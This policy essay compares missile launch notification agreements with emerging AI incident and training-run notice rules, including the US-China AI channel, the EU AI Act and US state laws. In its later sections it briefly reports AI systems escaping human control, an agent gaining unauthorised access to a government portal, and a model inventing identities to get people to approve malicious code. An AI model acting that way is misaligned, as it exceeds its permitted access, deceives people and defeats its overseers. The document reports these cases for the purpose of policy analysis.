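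The opponents also disagreed among themselves. Irsten reports that Russia and China resisted language on technical assistance that African states had requested. They could all support a demand for UN negotiations without settling what the code should contain. The notices were much less contentious. Bylica said the EU had taken several transparency measures almost word for word from the expert report, and Marchisio's summary records no major dispute about notices of manoeuvres or re-entries. The notices failed along with the rule on destroying satellites because both were part of the same package.

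American support was also limited. A State Department official praised the code in New York, but the UN's summary of the American speech that October does not mention it. Krepon thinks the Obama administration was content to let the EU lead and never fully endorsed the draft. Stronger American support might have persuaded some undecided governments, but it would have done little to reassure Russia and China.

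Krepon proposed that supporters start following the code without waiting for other countries, which could have joined later. This would have tested the code's notices and consultations in practice, but it would have left out two of the countries whose weapon tests had created the need for a code. The EU did not try his proposal.

### What survived

Much of the civil part of the code reappeared in guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose members include Russia and China, adopted 21 of them by consensus in June 2019. Like the code, the guidelines are voluntary, and they ask states to share contact details and orbital data, check for possible collisions and reduce the risks of uncontrolled re-entries.

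The guidelines do not derive directly from the EU's draft, however. The working group that wrote them started in 2010 and had 28 drafts under negotiation by October 2015. The two projects drew on many of the same practices, but the guidelines succeeded in a committee that does not deal with military uses, and they contain no rule of their own against destroying satellites. The code's former opponents still support work on sustainability. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers endorsed the long-term sustainability of space activities alongside their older demand to prevent an arms race, according to TASS's *BRICS countries call for prevention of arms race in space*.

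The military part of the code returned in narrower form as pledges against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which the United States and other governments, including the EU's members, have made since April 2022. The code's rule would also have applied in wartime, so its drafters had to deal with self-defence. A pledge about tests avoids the dispute over self-defence, because a state does not need to test a weapon on its own satellite to defend itself. Governments could also make these pledges without a conference to agree on a text.

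In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment. This time the proposal had come through the UN forum that the code's critics had favoured, and it contained no exception for self-defence. Russia and China voted against it and objected, as they had in the debate over the code, that it did not restrict weapons placed in orbit.

The Central Point of Contact and the yearly meetings have no real successor. A state can decide alone to follow the 2019 guidelines or refrain from testing, but a shared office requires governments to agree on who runs it and what it does with their messages.

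## What separates the arrangements that work from those that stalled

Governments still use the Hague Code and three bilateral agreements on launch notices. The EU's code of conduct never took effect, the joint American and Russian warning centre in Moscow never opened, and governments have done little to carry out the UN experts' 2013 list. The table compares the terms of these arrangements. It counts as one case the two American and Russian plans of 2000, for the centre and for a wider exchange of launch notices.

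| | US–Russia 1988 | US–Russia 2000 | Hague Code 2002 | India–Pakistan 2005 | Russia–China 2009 | UN report 2013 | EU draft 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two | Two | 145 states | Two | Two | Experts from 15 states, advising all | None |
| Legal force | Binding | Signed memoranda | Political | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Activity covered | ICBMs and SLBMs | Ballistic missiles above 500 km, most space launches | Ballistic missiles (undefined), space rockets | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Missiles above 2,000 km flying towards the other side, space rockets | Launches, risky manoeuvres, re-entries, emergencies, break-ups | Much the same, plus collisions |
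| Lead time | 24 hours | 24 hours to 30 days | None set | 72 hours | 24 hours to 30 days | "Timely" | "Timely" |
| Content | Date, launch area, impact area | Launch window, with sensor data on type, heading and impact | Class, window, launch area, direction | Five-day launch window | Category, date, time, launch area, impact area | No standard form | No standard form |
| Route | Risk reduction centres | Joint centre in Moscow | Website run by Austria | Foreign ministries and high commissions | Not public | None fixed | Central contact point |
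| Confidentiality | Confidential | Never applied | Confidential among subscribers | Public safety warnings also required | Confidential | Some items public | Open to affected states |
| Outside means of checking | Both sides' satellites and radars | The same, plus shared data | Only for the few states with such sensors | National sensors, public warnings | National sensors | Tracking of orbits, little for budgets or doctrine | Tracking of orbits |
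| Present state | In use | Never began | In use, uneven compliance | In use, both sides report missed notices | Extended to December 2030 | Endorsed, little carried out | Abandoned |

Legal force explains little of the difference. The Hague Code has lasted 24 years although it is only a political promise, while the American and Russian governments signed both memoranda of 2000 but never carried out either. Five other explanations are more plausible.

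### Both sides fear the same false alarm

The agreement between Russia and China reflects this fear, since it covers only missiles that fly roughly towards the other country. China and India also notify each other of the activities that worry them. They must announce exercises of 5,000 or more troops near their disputed border 15 days ahead, and must also announce flights by military aircraft within 10 km of the line between their forces. They have no agreement on missile tests because, according to Alberque and colleagues, neither country tests missiles in the other's direction. Geography also helps explain why China has no agreement with the United States.

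The American and Russian plans of 2000 fit this explanation worst. They followed a false alarm, and Bush and Putin were still discussing the danger in 2008, yet the centre never opened. One reason may be that the 1988 agreement already covered tests of the most threatening missiles, so the new plans would have added less safety than the first agreement did. A shared fear seems to start negotiations, but governments can share it for years without finishing them.

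### Others can see the event anyway

Early-warning satellites detect missile tests whether or not anyone announces them, so a notice reveals little, and the other side will probably find out if one is false or missing. The 1988 agreement fits this description well. The UN experts' proposals on military doctrine and spending fit it least, because outsiders can hardly check either.

A launch notice helps a rival prepare to record the flight, but the agreements that have lasted reduce this drawback. The 1988 agreement lets a country give only the quadrant of the ocean for a submarine launch, and the Russian–Chinese agreement allows each side two unannounced launches a year.

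The EU's code fits this explanation least well, because it stalled even though other states would soon have noticed a breach of its main rule. A rule that is easy to check is more attractive to a government that intends to follow it, but a government that wants to keep testing weapons has another reason to refuse it.

### The scope is narrow and defined

The 1988 US–Soviet agreement and the Russian–Chinese one are both narrow and define exactly which launches they cover. The EU's code was much broader, and its provisions for advance notice failed along with the more disputed parts. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, advises that a single confidence-building measure may work as well as a package, and that governments can start with any measure and build on it.

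The Hague Code fits this pattern worst, because its terms are loose but its members still meet every year. The vagueness may have helped it last, since a state that can decide for itself what it must announce seldom has a reason to leave.

There is one partial count of the notices that the Code's members actually send. According to figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American risk reduction center sent 372 messages under the Code from 2017 to 2022. Most were presumably launch notices, since a country owes only one declaration a year. The center recorded no incoming messages in 2017 or 2018 and 209 over the next four years. The zeros may mean only that other governments' notices stayed on the Austrian website.

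A narrow scope also has a drawback, since the 1988 agreement did not cover Russia's Oreshnik and the 2005 one did not cover India's stray BrahMos. These agreements have lasted partly because they exclude launches that would have strained them.

### Larger disputes stay outside

The 1988 agreement survived the end of START and New START because its negotiators had taken it out of the arms control treaty. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has also lasted. Alberque and colleagues suggest this may be because the two navies negotiated it and run it themselves, somewhat removed from politics.

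After 2001, NATO and Russia began a joint airspace project to spot hijacked airliners. Centres in Warsaw and Moscow exchanged radar data, the system began working in 2011, and the two sides practised with it in three exercises. They had no dispute about hijackings, but the project was part of a wider partnership between NATO and Russia, and it ended in 2014 when Russia annexed Crimea.

Heavy use doesn't protect an arrangement either. The American center received 921 notices in 2017 under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and the center's figures show no notices under it for the next two years.

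Russia's two attempts at a fuller exchange offer the most useful comparison. Its 2009 agreement with China has much the same deadlines as the memorandum it signed with the United States in December 2000. Russia refused to carry out the memorandum because of missile defence, but it has kept the Chinese agreement for 17 years. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese agreement covers fewer launches and Russia and China have had good relations throughout. Still, it suggests that the notice requirements themselves did not stop the American memorandum.

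Russia still keeps its launch notices to the United States separate from its other disputes. In August 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed an appeal by 41 countries for launch notices as legally unfounded, but said that Russia and the United States notify each other on a mutual basis, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). There is also less arms control left to complicate the agreement. New START has expired, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that in November the three leaders announced no new arms control talks and set no timetable for their dialogue on nuclear risks.

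The 2013 UN report fits this explanation worst. Its experts set aside the argument over a treaty on space weapons and agreed on a list of voluntary measures, but states have done little with them. Keeping a measure out of a dispute removes an obstacle, but someone still has to want the notices enough to set up a way of sending them.

### Those who must comply helped to write it

UNODA says confidence-building measures are most successful when all sides have "full national ownership" of them. The complaints about how the EU drafted its code support this view, as does Iran's similar complaint about the Hague Code. The 1988 agreement, which both governments drafted, also fits.

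This explanation is of little use for agreements between two countries, though, because both governments always help write them. The plans of 2000 fit it worst, since American and Russian negotiators wrote all of the texts and neither country carried them out. The pattern is also weak among the wider arrangements. Only members of an export control group wrote the first draft of the Hague Code, but 145 states have joined it. Experts from China, Russia and the United States helped write the 2013 report, which recommended registration, but Russia has now stopped reporting its military satellites. Taking part in the drafting does not seem to commit a government to much, although being left out gives it a good reason to object.

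### Modest agreements and ambitious ones

Alberque and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that modest, clearly defined agreements that address real security concerns endure, while broader and more intrusive systems often fail when the parties lack a shared interest. They also judged bilateral agreements the most durable.

What a government has to do seems to matter more than how many others have joined. Of the five bilateral arrangements among these cases, counting the two plans of 2000 separately, three are in use and two never began. The Hague Code has many members but requires little of each, and it has lasted. A notice requires one message, whereas the joint centre would have required foreign officers in Moscow, shared warning data and agreements on tax and liability.

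The pattern may have another cause. Governments tend to propose ambitious systems when relations are good, as American and Russian leaders did in the late 1990s and NATO and Russia did after 2001. Relations then worsened, and the systems failed. Even a well-designed system could fail because it depended on goodwill that did not last. Alberque and colleagues themselves write that success depends less on technical design than on political willingness to reduce risks, which makes it harder to credit modest design for the arrangements that worked.

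The study had British government funding and recommends more notification agreements, but it openly describes failures, including those of the India–Pakistan agreement. That modest, bilateral agreement has lasted more than 20 years without working particularly well.

Of the five explanations, separation from larger disputes best accounts for why some American and Russian arrangements succeeded and others failed. Modest scope comes second, but the two are hard to distinguish, because opponents have fewer reasons to link an agreement to other issues when it requires little.

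### The limits of the evidence

Seven cases are too few to decide among five explanations, especially when the same few governments appear in several of the cases. The missile agreements also keep their notices confidential, so outsiders mostly know whether an arrangement still exists but not how well it works.

An arrangement can continue because it takes almost no effort. From 2017 to 2022 the American center sent and received exactly seven messages a year under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, although neither the United States nor Russia had announced such a test since 1992. The messages may have had some value as a routine, but their regularity is no evidence that they made anyone safer. Likewise, the long life of the 1988 agreement shows only that both governments find it useful or easy to maintain.

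No one can count the wars that notices have prevented, either. Suppose that without notices, the chance of a misread test starting a nuclear war were 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of avoiding such a war for the 38 years since 1988 would still be about 96% (0.999^38). If notices removed the danger completely, the chance would be 100%, so the absence of war is almost as likely without notices as with them. Even if the yearly risk without notices were 1 in 100, the chance of avoiding war over those 38 years would be about 68%.

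Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite a 2023 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, according to which nuclear risk is hard to measure because nuclear use is extremely rare and the risk depends on what leaders perceive and intend. They argue from individual episodes instead. They think Norway's letter of December 1994 would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through the Russian risk reduction center. This is plausible, but it rests on a single failure. A count of false alarms with and without notice would be better evidence, because false alarms are more common than wars, but armed forces seldom publish such counts.

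*Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) reports on two games that the American research organisation RAND ran in the spring of 1986. The players acted out a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union in which possible European confidence-building measures were in force. The researchers found no evidence that the measures could reduce miscalculation or misunderstanding, but the measures did not appear to make misunderstandings worse. The players tended to rely on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions.

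Two games are a small sample, and they did not test launch notices. An officer comparing a radar track with a notice has a simpler task than a leader judging a rival's intentions in a crisis. But the players neglected evidence, and that matters for launch notices too, because a notice cannot reassure a leader who has already decided what the launch means.

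## Notices about AI that exist in 2026

No agreement on artificial intelligence fully matches the agreements on launch notices. The closest is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. It is for things that have already gone wrong, so neither government has to use it to announce a training run or the release of a model. Some laws require developers to announce such activities, but only to regulators or the public, and the regulators don't have to tell other governments.

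### The dialogue agreed in May

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year their governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After Donald Trump visited China in mid-May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

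US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fairly narrow purpose, to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. That would mainly require the two governments to coordinate against third parties, rather than reassure each other about their own activities.

The day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that a country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, a worry much closer to the one behind launch notices. Her proposals included a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured incident reporting, but only if it was mutual. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Neither scholar spoke for the Chinese government, but the agreement in September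 included a channel of the kind Xiao had suggested.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about 18.

### The September agreement

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Bessent was already telling the American broadcaster CNBC that both sides had agreed to a hotline, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

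The talks in Manhattan were part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI channel therefore began among officials who deal mainly with tariffs, whereas the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers belong to the State Department and the Russian defence ministry. This setting helps because trade officials were already meeting regularly, but a breakdown in the trade talks could hold up the AI channel too, much as missile defence held up the American and Russian plans of 2000.

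Stanciuc reported that the negotiators left one large dispute, over American controls on exports of AI chips, out of the talks. China took part even though, less than two weeks earlier, American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models through "distillation", which means training a model on another model's outputs.

Both governments confirmed the agreement on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The American text is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's full list of outcomes, with AI seventh and a loan of two pandas eighth. The two passages on AI are nearly identical, but they differ in a few words:

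| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. China's text does not use it, and neither text defines its term. The difference in wording is harmless as long as American officials treat "super intelligence" and "AI" as synonyms. But superintelligence ordinarily means AI far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid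 reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

### The Chinese cargo ship

A recent American mistake shows what such a channel might be for. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September, based on four sources. In the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst in a US special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the case.

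Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the channel, pointing out that Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN's report. The timing is weak evidence, because the presidents had agreed on the AI dialogue in May and officials must have prepared the proposal before 18 September. Neither government has linked the two events.

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have had to decide whether the United States had made a mistake or was looking for a confrontation. A quick explanation could have helped, but officials might not have treated the boarding as an AI incident, because people had acted on the model's false report with ships and aircraft. The crisis memorandum that the two militaries also agreed in September to conclude might have seemed more appropriate. With no rule for choosing between the two channels, each office could have assumed that the other would send the message.

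### Bessent's account and the November round

Bessent described the channel on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and the wider dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese translation by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, he said Washington and Beijing were still setting up the channel.

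EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that he wanted either side to be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. This would allow a warning without requiring one, and such a channel can go unused, as India's hotline to Pakistan did after the BrahMos accident of 2022.

Bessent also expected the two governments to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest his account comes to covering planned activities, but it concerns testing methods. Chinese officials could explain how they test models for dangerous abilities without mentioning that a Chinese company will release a model next week.

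It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The presidents met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention a round of the dialogue or the incident channel.

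BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a larger result, an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI. According to the article, Trump also said that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means. The article is weak evidence of a new commitment, because BigGo is a news aggregator and the Chinese account doesn't mention minimum guardrails. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides were still divided over AI chips and export controls.

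Five days after the summit, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in a caption to an essay by Gilad Abiri. Officials may have met quietly, counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue, or missed the planned date. In any case, the channel still has no public operating rules.

### What the two governments have not defined

Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. This is a practical problem because there are so many possible cases. According to Huxiu, the British research organisation CLTR had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI systems escaping human control by August, 306 of them in July alone. At July's rate, issuing a warning for one incident in a hundred would produce about three messages a month, while a much stricter test might produce none for years.

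Two cases from the summer, both mentioned by ChinaTechNews.com, show how hard it is to decide which incidents one government should explain to another. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both involved American models acting in ways that could alarm a foreign government, but neither obviously harmed China. American officials could reasonably think they owed an explanation to Australia but not to Beijing, while Chinese officials could just as reasonably want to know whether the same agent was now trying to get into their own portals.

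Someone also has to decide whether a case meets the threshold. If the country where the incident began decides alone, it can keep quiet about anything embarrassing. Giving the other country a right to demand an explanation would solve that problem, but that country could use its questions to probe its rival's laboratories. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who would judge what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China wanted the rule to be reciprocal. Cai had made much the same demand in May.

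Neither side has publicly named the office that would send and receive warnings. Bessent has led for the United States, but Huxiu found no clear Chinese counterpart for the hotline, and EconoTimes noted in mid-November that neither government had publicly said who would staff it. The choice of office matters because a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it, as apparently happened with Norway's letter. A warning about an AI agent breaking into power companies would have to reach the people who defend those companies' networks, and a trade official would not normally know whom to call.

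The public texts also set no time limit, so "prompt" could mean an hour or a week. A missile's flight time determines how quickly notice of a launch must arrive. AI incidents vary much more, from an agent that is still copying itself onto foreign servers to a theft of model weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) that a company discovers months later.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the November talks should decide, among other things, which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what to do if a side fails to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that they had run out of time in September and left these specifics for the next round. The commentary also says the rules should be binding in some way, which goes further than Bessent's account. A penalty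 would be hard to agree on. The 1988 launch agreement works without one, but satellites reveal unannounced launches. Many AI incidents leave no trace abroad, so a government that stayed silent might never have to explain itself.

### Training notices in the European Union

Developers have firmer duties than governments do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the closest existing equivalent of a launch notice for a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets that threshold or the developer knows that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer may argue in it that the model still does not pose a systemic risk. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and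 under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine developers for breaching them began a year later.

The phrase about knowing in advance matters because a large cluster can cross the threshold within days. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second after allowing for idle time. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 69 hours and 10^26 in about 29 days. If the two weeks started only when the run crossed the threshold, the Commission might not hear of the run until its 17th day. But developers reserve their computers long before they start, and the Commission, in guidelines published in July 2025, expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run. The notice can therefore arrive before or soon after training begins.

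Notice under the EU's AI Act is still a weak guide to what is happening in a particular data centre, because the Act doesn't require a start date or a location. It is aimed at models that developers place on the EU market, so it generally won't cover a model that a foreign laboratory keeps for its own use. It also exempts AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A rival government would probably worry most about those systems.

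The developer of a model in the systemic-risk category must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. The first is due within two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

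### Duties in the United States

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required more advance information than the European rule does. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the federal government about "ongoing or planned" training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering the next six months. The order also told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the quarterly reporting requirement.

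Since then, the federal government has received notice before a release only if the developer agreed to give it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models for testing before and after their release. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and both companies continued to work with it. An official who tests an unreleased model learns far more than a notice could convey, but a company with no such agreement can release a model without telling the center.

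State law has filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require notice of a training run, but these larger companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California may therefore learn about a model that the public has never seen.

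Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one at the Australian portal, would often fall outside the definition.

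New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. There is no evidence yet of how this works in practice. Both state laws are also less secure than a federal one. Congress could override them, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

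The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, large models | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows it will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission |
| EU, incidents | Serious incident involving such a model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The incident and possible corrective measures | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
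| California, releases | New model above 10^26 FLOP | Before or at release | Intended uses and limits; risk assessments from large companies | The public |
| California, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour alert, an appropriate authority |
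| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours | Date, short description, why it qualifies | Department of Financial Services |
| US federal order, 2023 to January 2025 | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Continuing reports | Planned training, security of weights, test results | Federal government |

China's 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The authorities therefore know about most chatbots on the Chinese market. The rules set no computation threshold, so a very large training run does not by itself require a filing under them.

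### Between domestic reports and foreign governments

None of these rules requires a government to tell another state about a planned training run or release, but some information crosses borders anyway. The most important example is the European notice, which American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe must also give, so a foreign authority may learn of their largest models directly from them. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, though the list covers only models that the Commission has already classified. The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but it does not have to.

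Allies sometimes learn more. In late 2024 the American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release, so a British government body knew about an American release in advance. The testing depended on the company's consent and on a trust between the two governments that the United States and China do not share.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, comes closer to an obligation. It commits its parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold or deadline, and China did not help negotiate it.

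Domestic reporting is also poorly connected to the incident channel. If a Californian company discovers that its model has deceived it and escaped monitoring, but there is no immediate danger to life, the company may lawfully wait 15 days before telling the Office of Emergency Services. Bessent's "prompt" warning could therefore start with a report that is already two weeks old. The state may pass the report to the federal government but does not have to. Federal officials would then have to decide whether the case was serious enough to warn China about, under a threshold that the two governments have not published, and find someone in Beijing to receive the warning.

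## Drafting an AI notice on the pattern of a launch notice

Existing rules require developers to report to regulators, and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing covers only incidents. Under an arrangement closer to a launch notice, one government would tell another about an AI activity before it begins. Researchers have proposed several parts of such an arrangement, but mostly for other purposes.

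### Who has drawn the comparison

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held an early workshop on confidence-building measures for large AI models. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the measures participants identified. The participants could not settle which model behaviours would count as an incident, why anyone would take part, or how to report accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They also left out cyber risks because they thought these needed a separate forum.

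Four of the contributors later referred to launch notices directly. In March 2024, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that Russia had kept sharing information about missile launches after it invaded Ukraine, and called for a similar exchange on military AI. However, they wanted governments to exchange test results, including those from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Governments would learn far more about a model from such results than they learn about a missile from a launch notice, but would get no advance warning of an activity. Three months later, Ruhl (2024) also drew on past practice in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

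Advance notice is clearest in proposals for domestic law. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies tell their own government about planned frontier training runs. Regulators might later have to approve the runs, as they already approve rocket launches, and an international agency would monitor the national systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further with a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. This makes the treaty closer to arms control than to a launch notice, which doesn't require approval.

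*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, borrows more from the launch arrangements than any other proposal. It dates from the weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and suggests an "AI Risk Reduction Center" modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. A State Department official would direct the American centre, with a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Elmgren and Koh want a new line partly because the existing ones are slow and unreliable. The telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001.

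In September, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* added a proposal for a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions and notification procedures, and to review incidents afterwards.

Both plans provide for notices to a rival, but only about things that have gone wrong. Belfield's plan covers activities that have not started, but the notice goes to the developer's own government. An AI notice on the pattern of a launch notice would have to go to a rival before the activity starts. Some analysts would consider that too ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the US and China should exchange technical best practices rather than negotiate anything like an arms control deal.

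### Which activity is most like a launch

A launch notice is useful because other states can see the launch, have little time to react and might make a terrible mistake. AI activities differ a great deal on all of these points:

| Activity | What another state can observe | How soon it might react | Mistake that a notice could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test | Exhaust plume and radar track | Minutes | Taking a test for a nuclear attack |
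| Large training run | The building and its power supply, but not what the chips compute | Weeks or months | Taking a commercial run for a secret military project |
| Release of a model | The model itself, once it is public | Days or weeks | Few, since the release explains itself |
| Internal use of AI for AI research | Almost nothing | Months, perhaps less | Overestimating or overlooking a rival's sudden progress |
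| Cyber test that escapes | Intrusions into its own networks | Minutes or hours | Taking an accident for a deliberate attack |

A model release is the easiest AI activity to announce and the least likely to be misunderstood. Advance notice could still be useful if the model is good at finding software flaws, because other countries could fix their systems before the release. Such a notice would be more like a launch warning that helps mariners avoid danger than one that keeps a radar crew from mistaking the launch for an attack.

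Internal use is much harder for outsiders to observe. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that companies use their new systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research without anyone outside noticing. They cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They want companies to report such indicators to governments, and states to develop norms for reporting early signs of a sudden acceleration. A percentage that rises over several months has no start date to announce, so a regular declaration, like the annual ones under the Hague Code, would suit it better than a notice.

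A training run has a start date, and a rival could plausibly misjudge the run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten or sabotage rival AI projects that they consider destabilising. They also want governments to coordinate so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. A false alarm that led to such an attack would have serious consequences, but the attacker would have had weeks to check its information.

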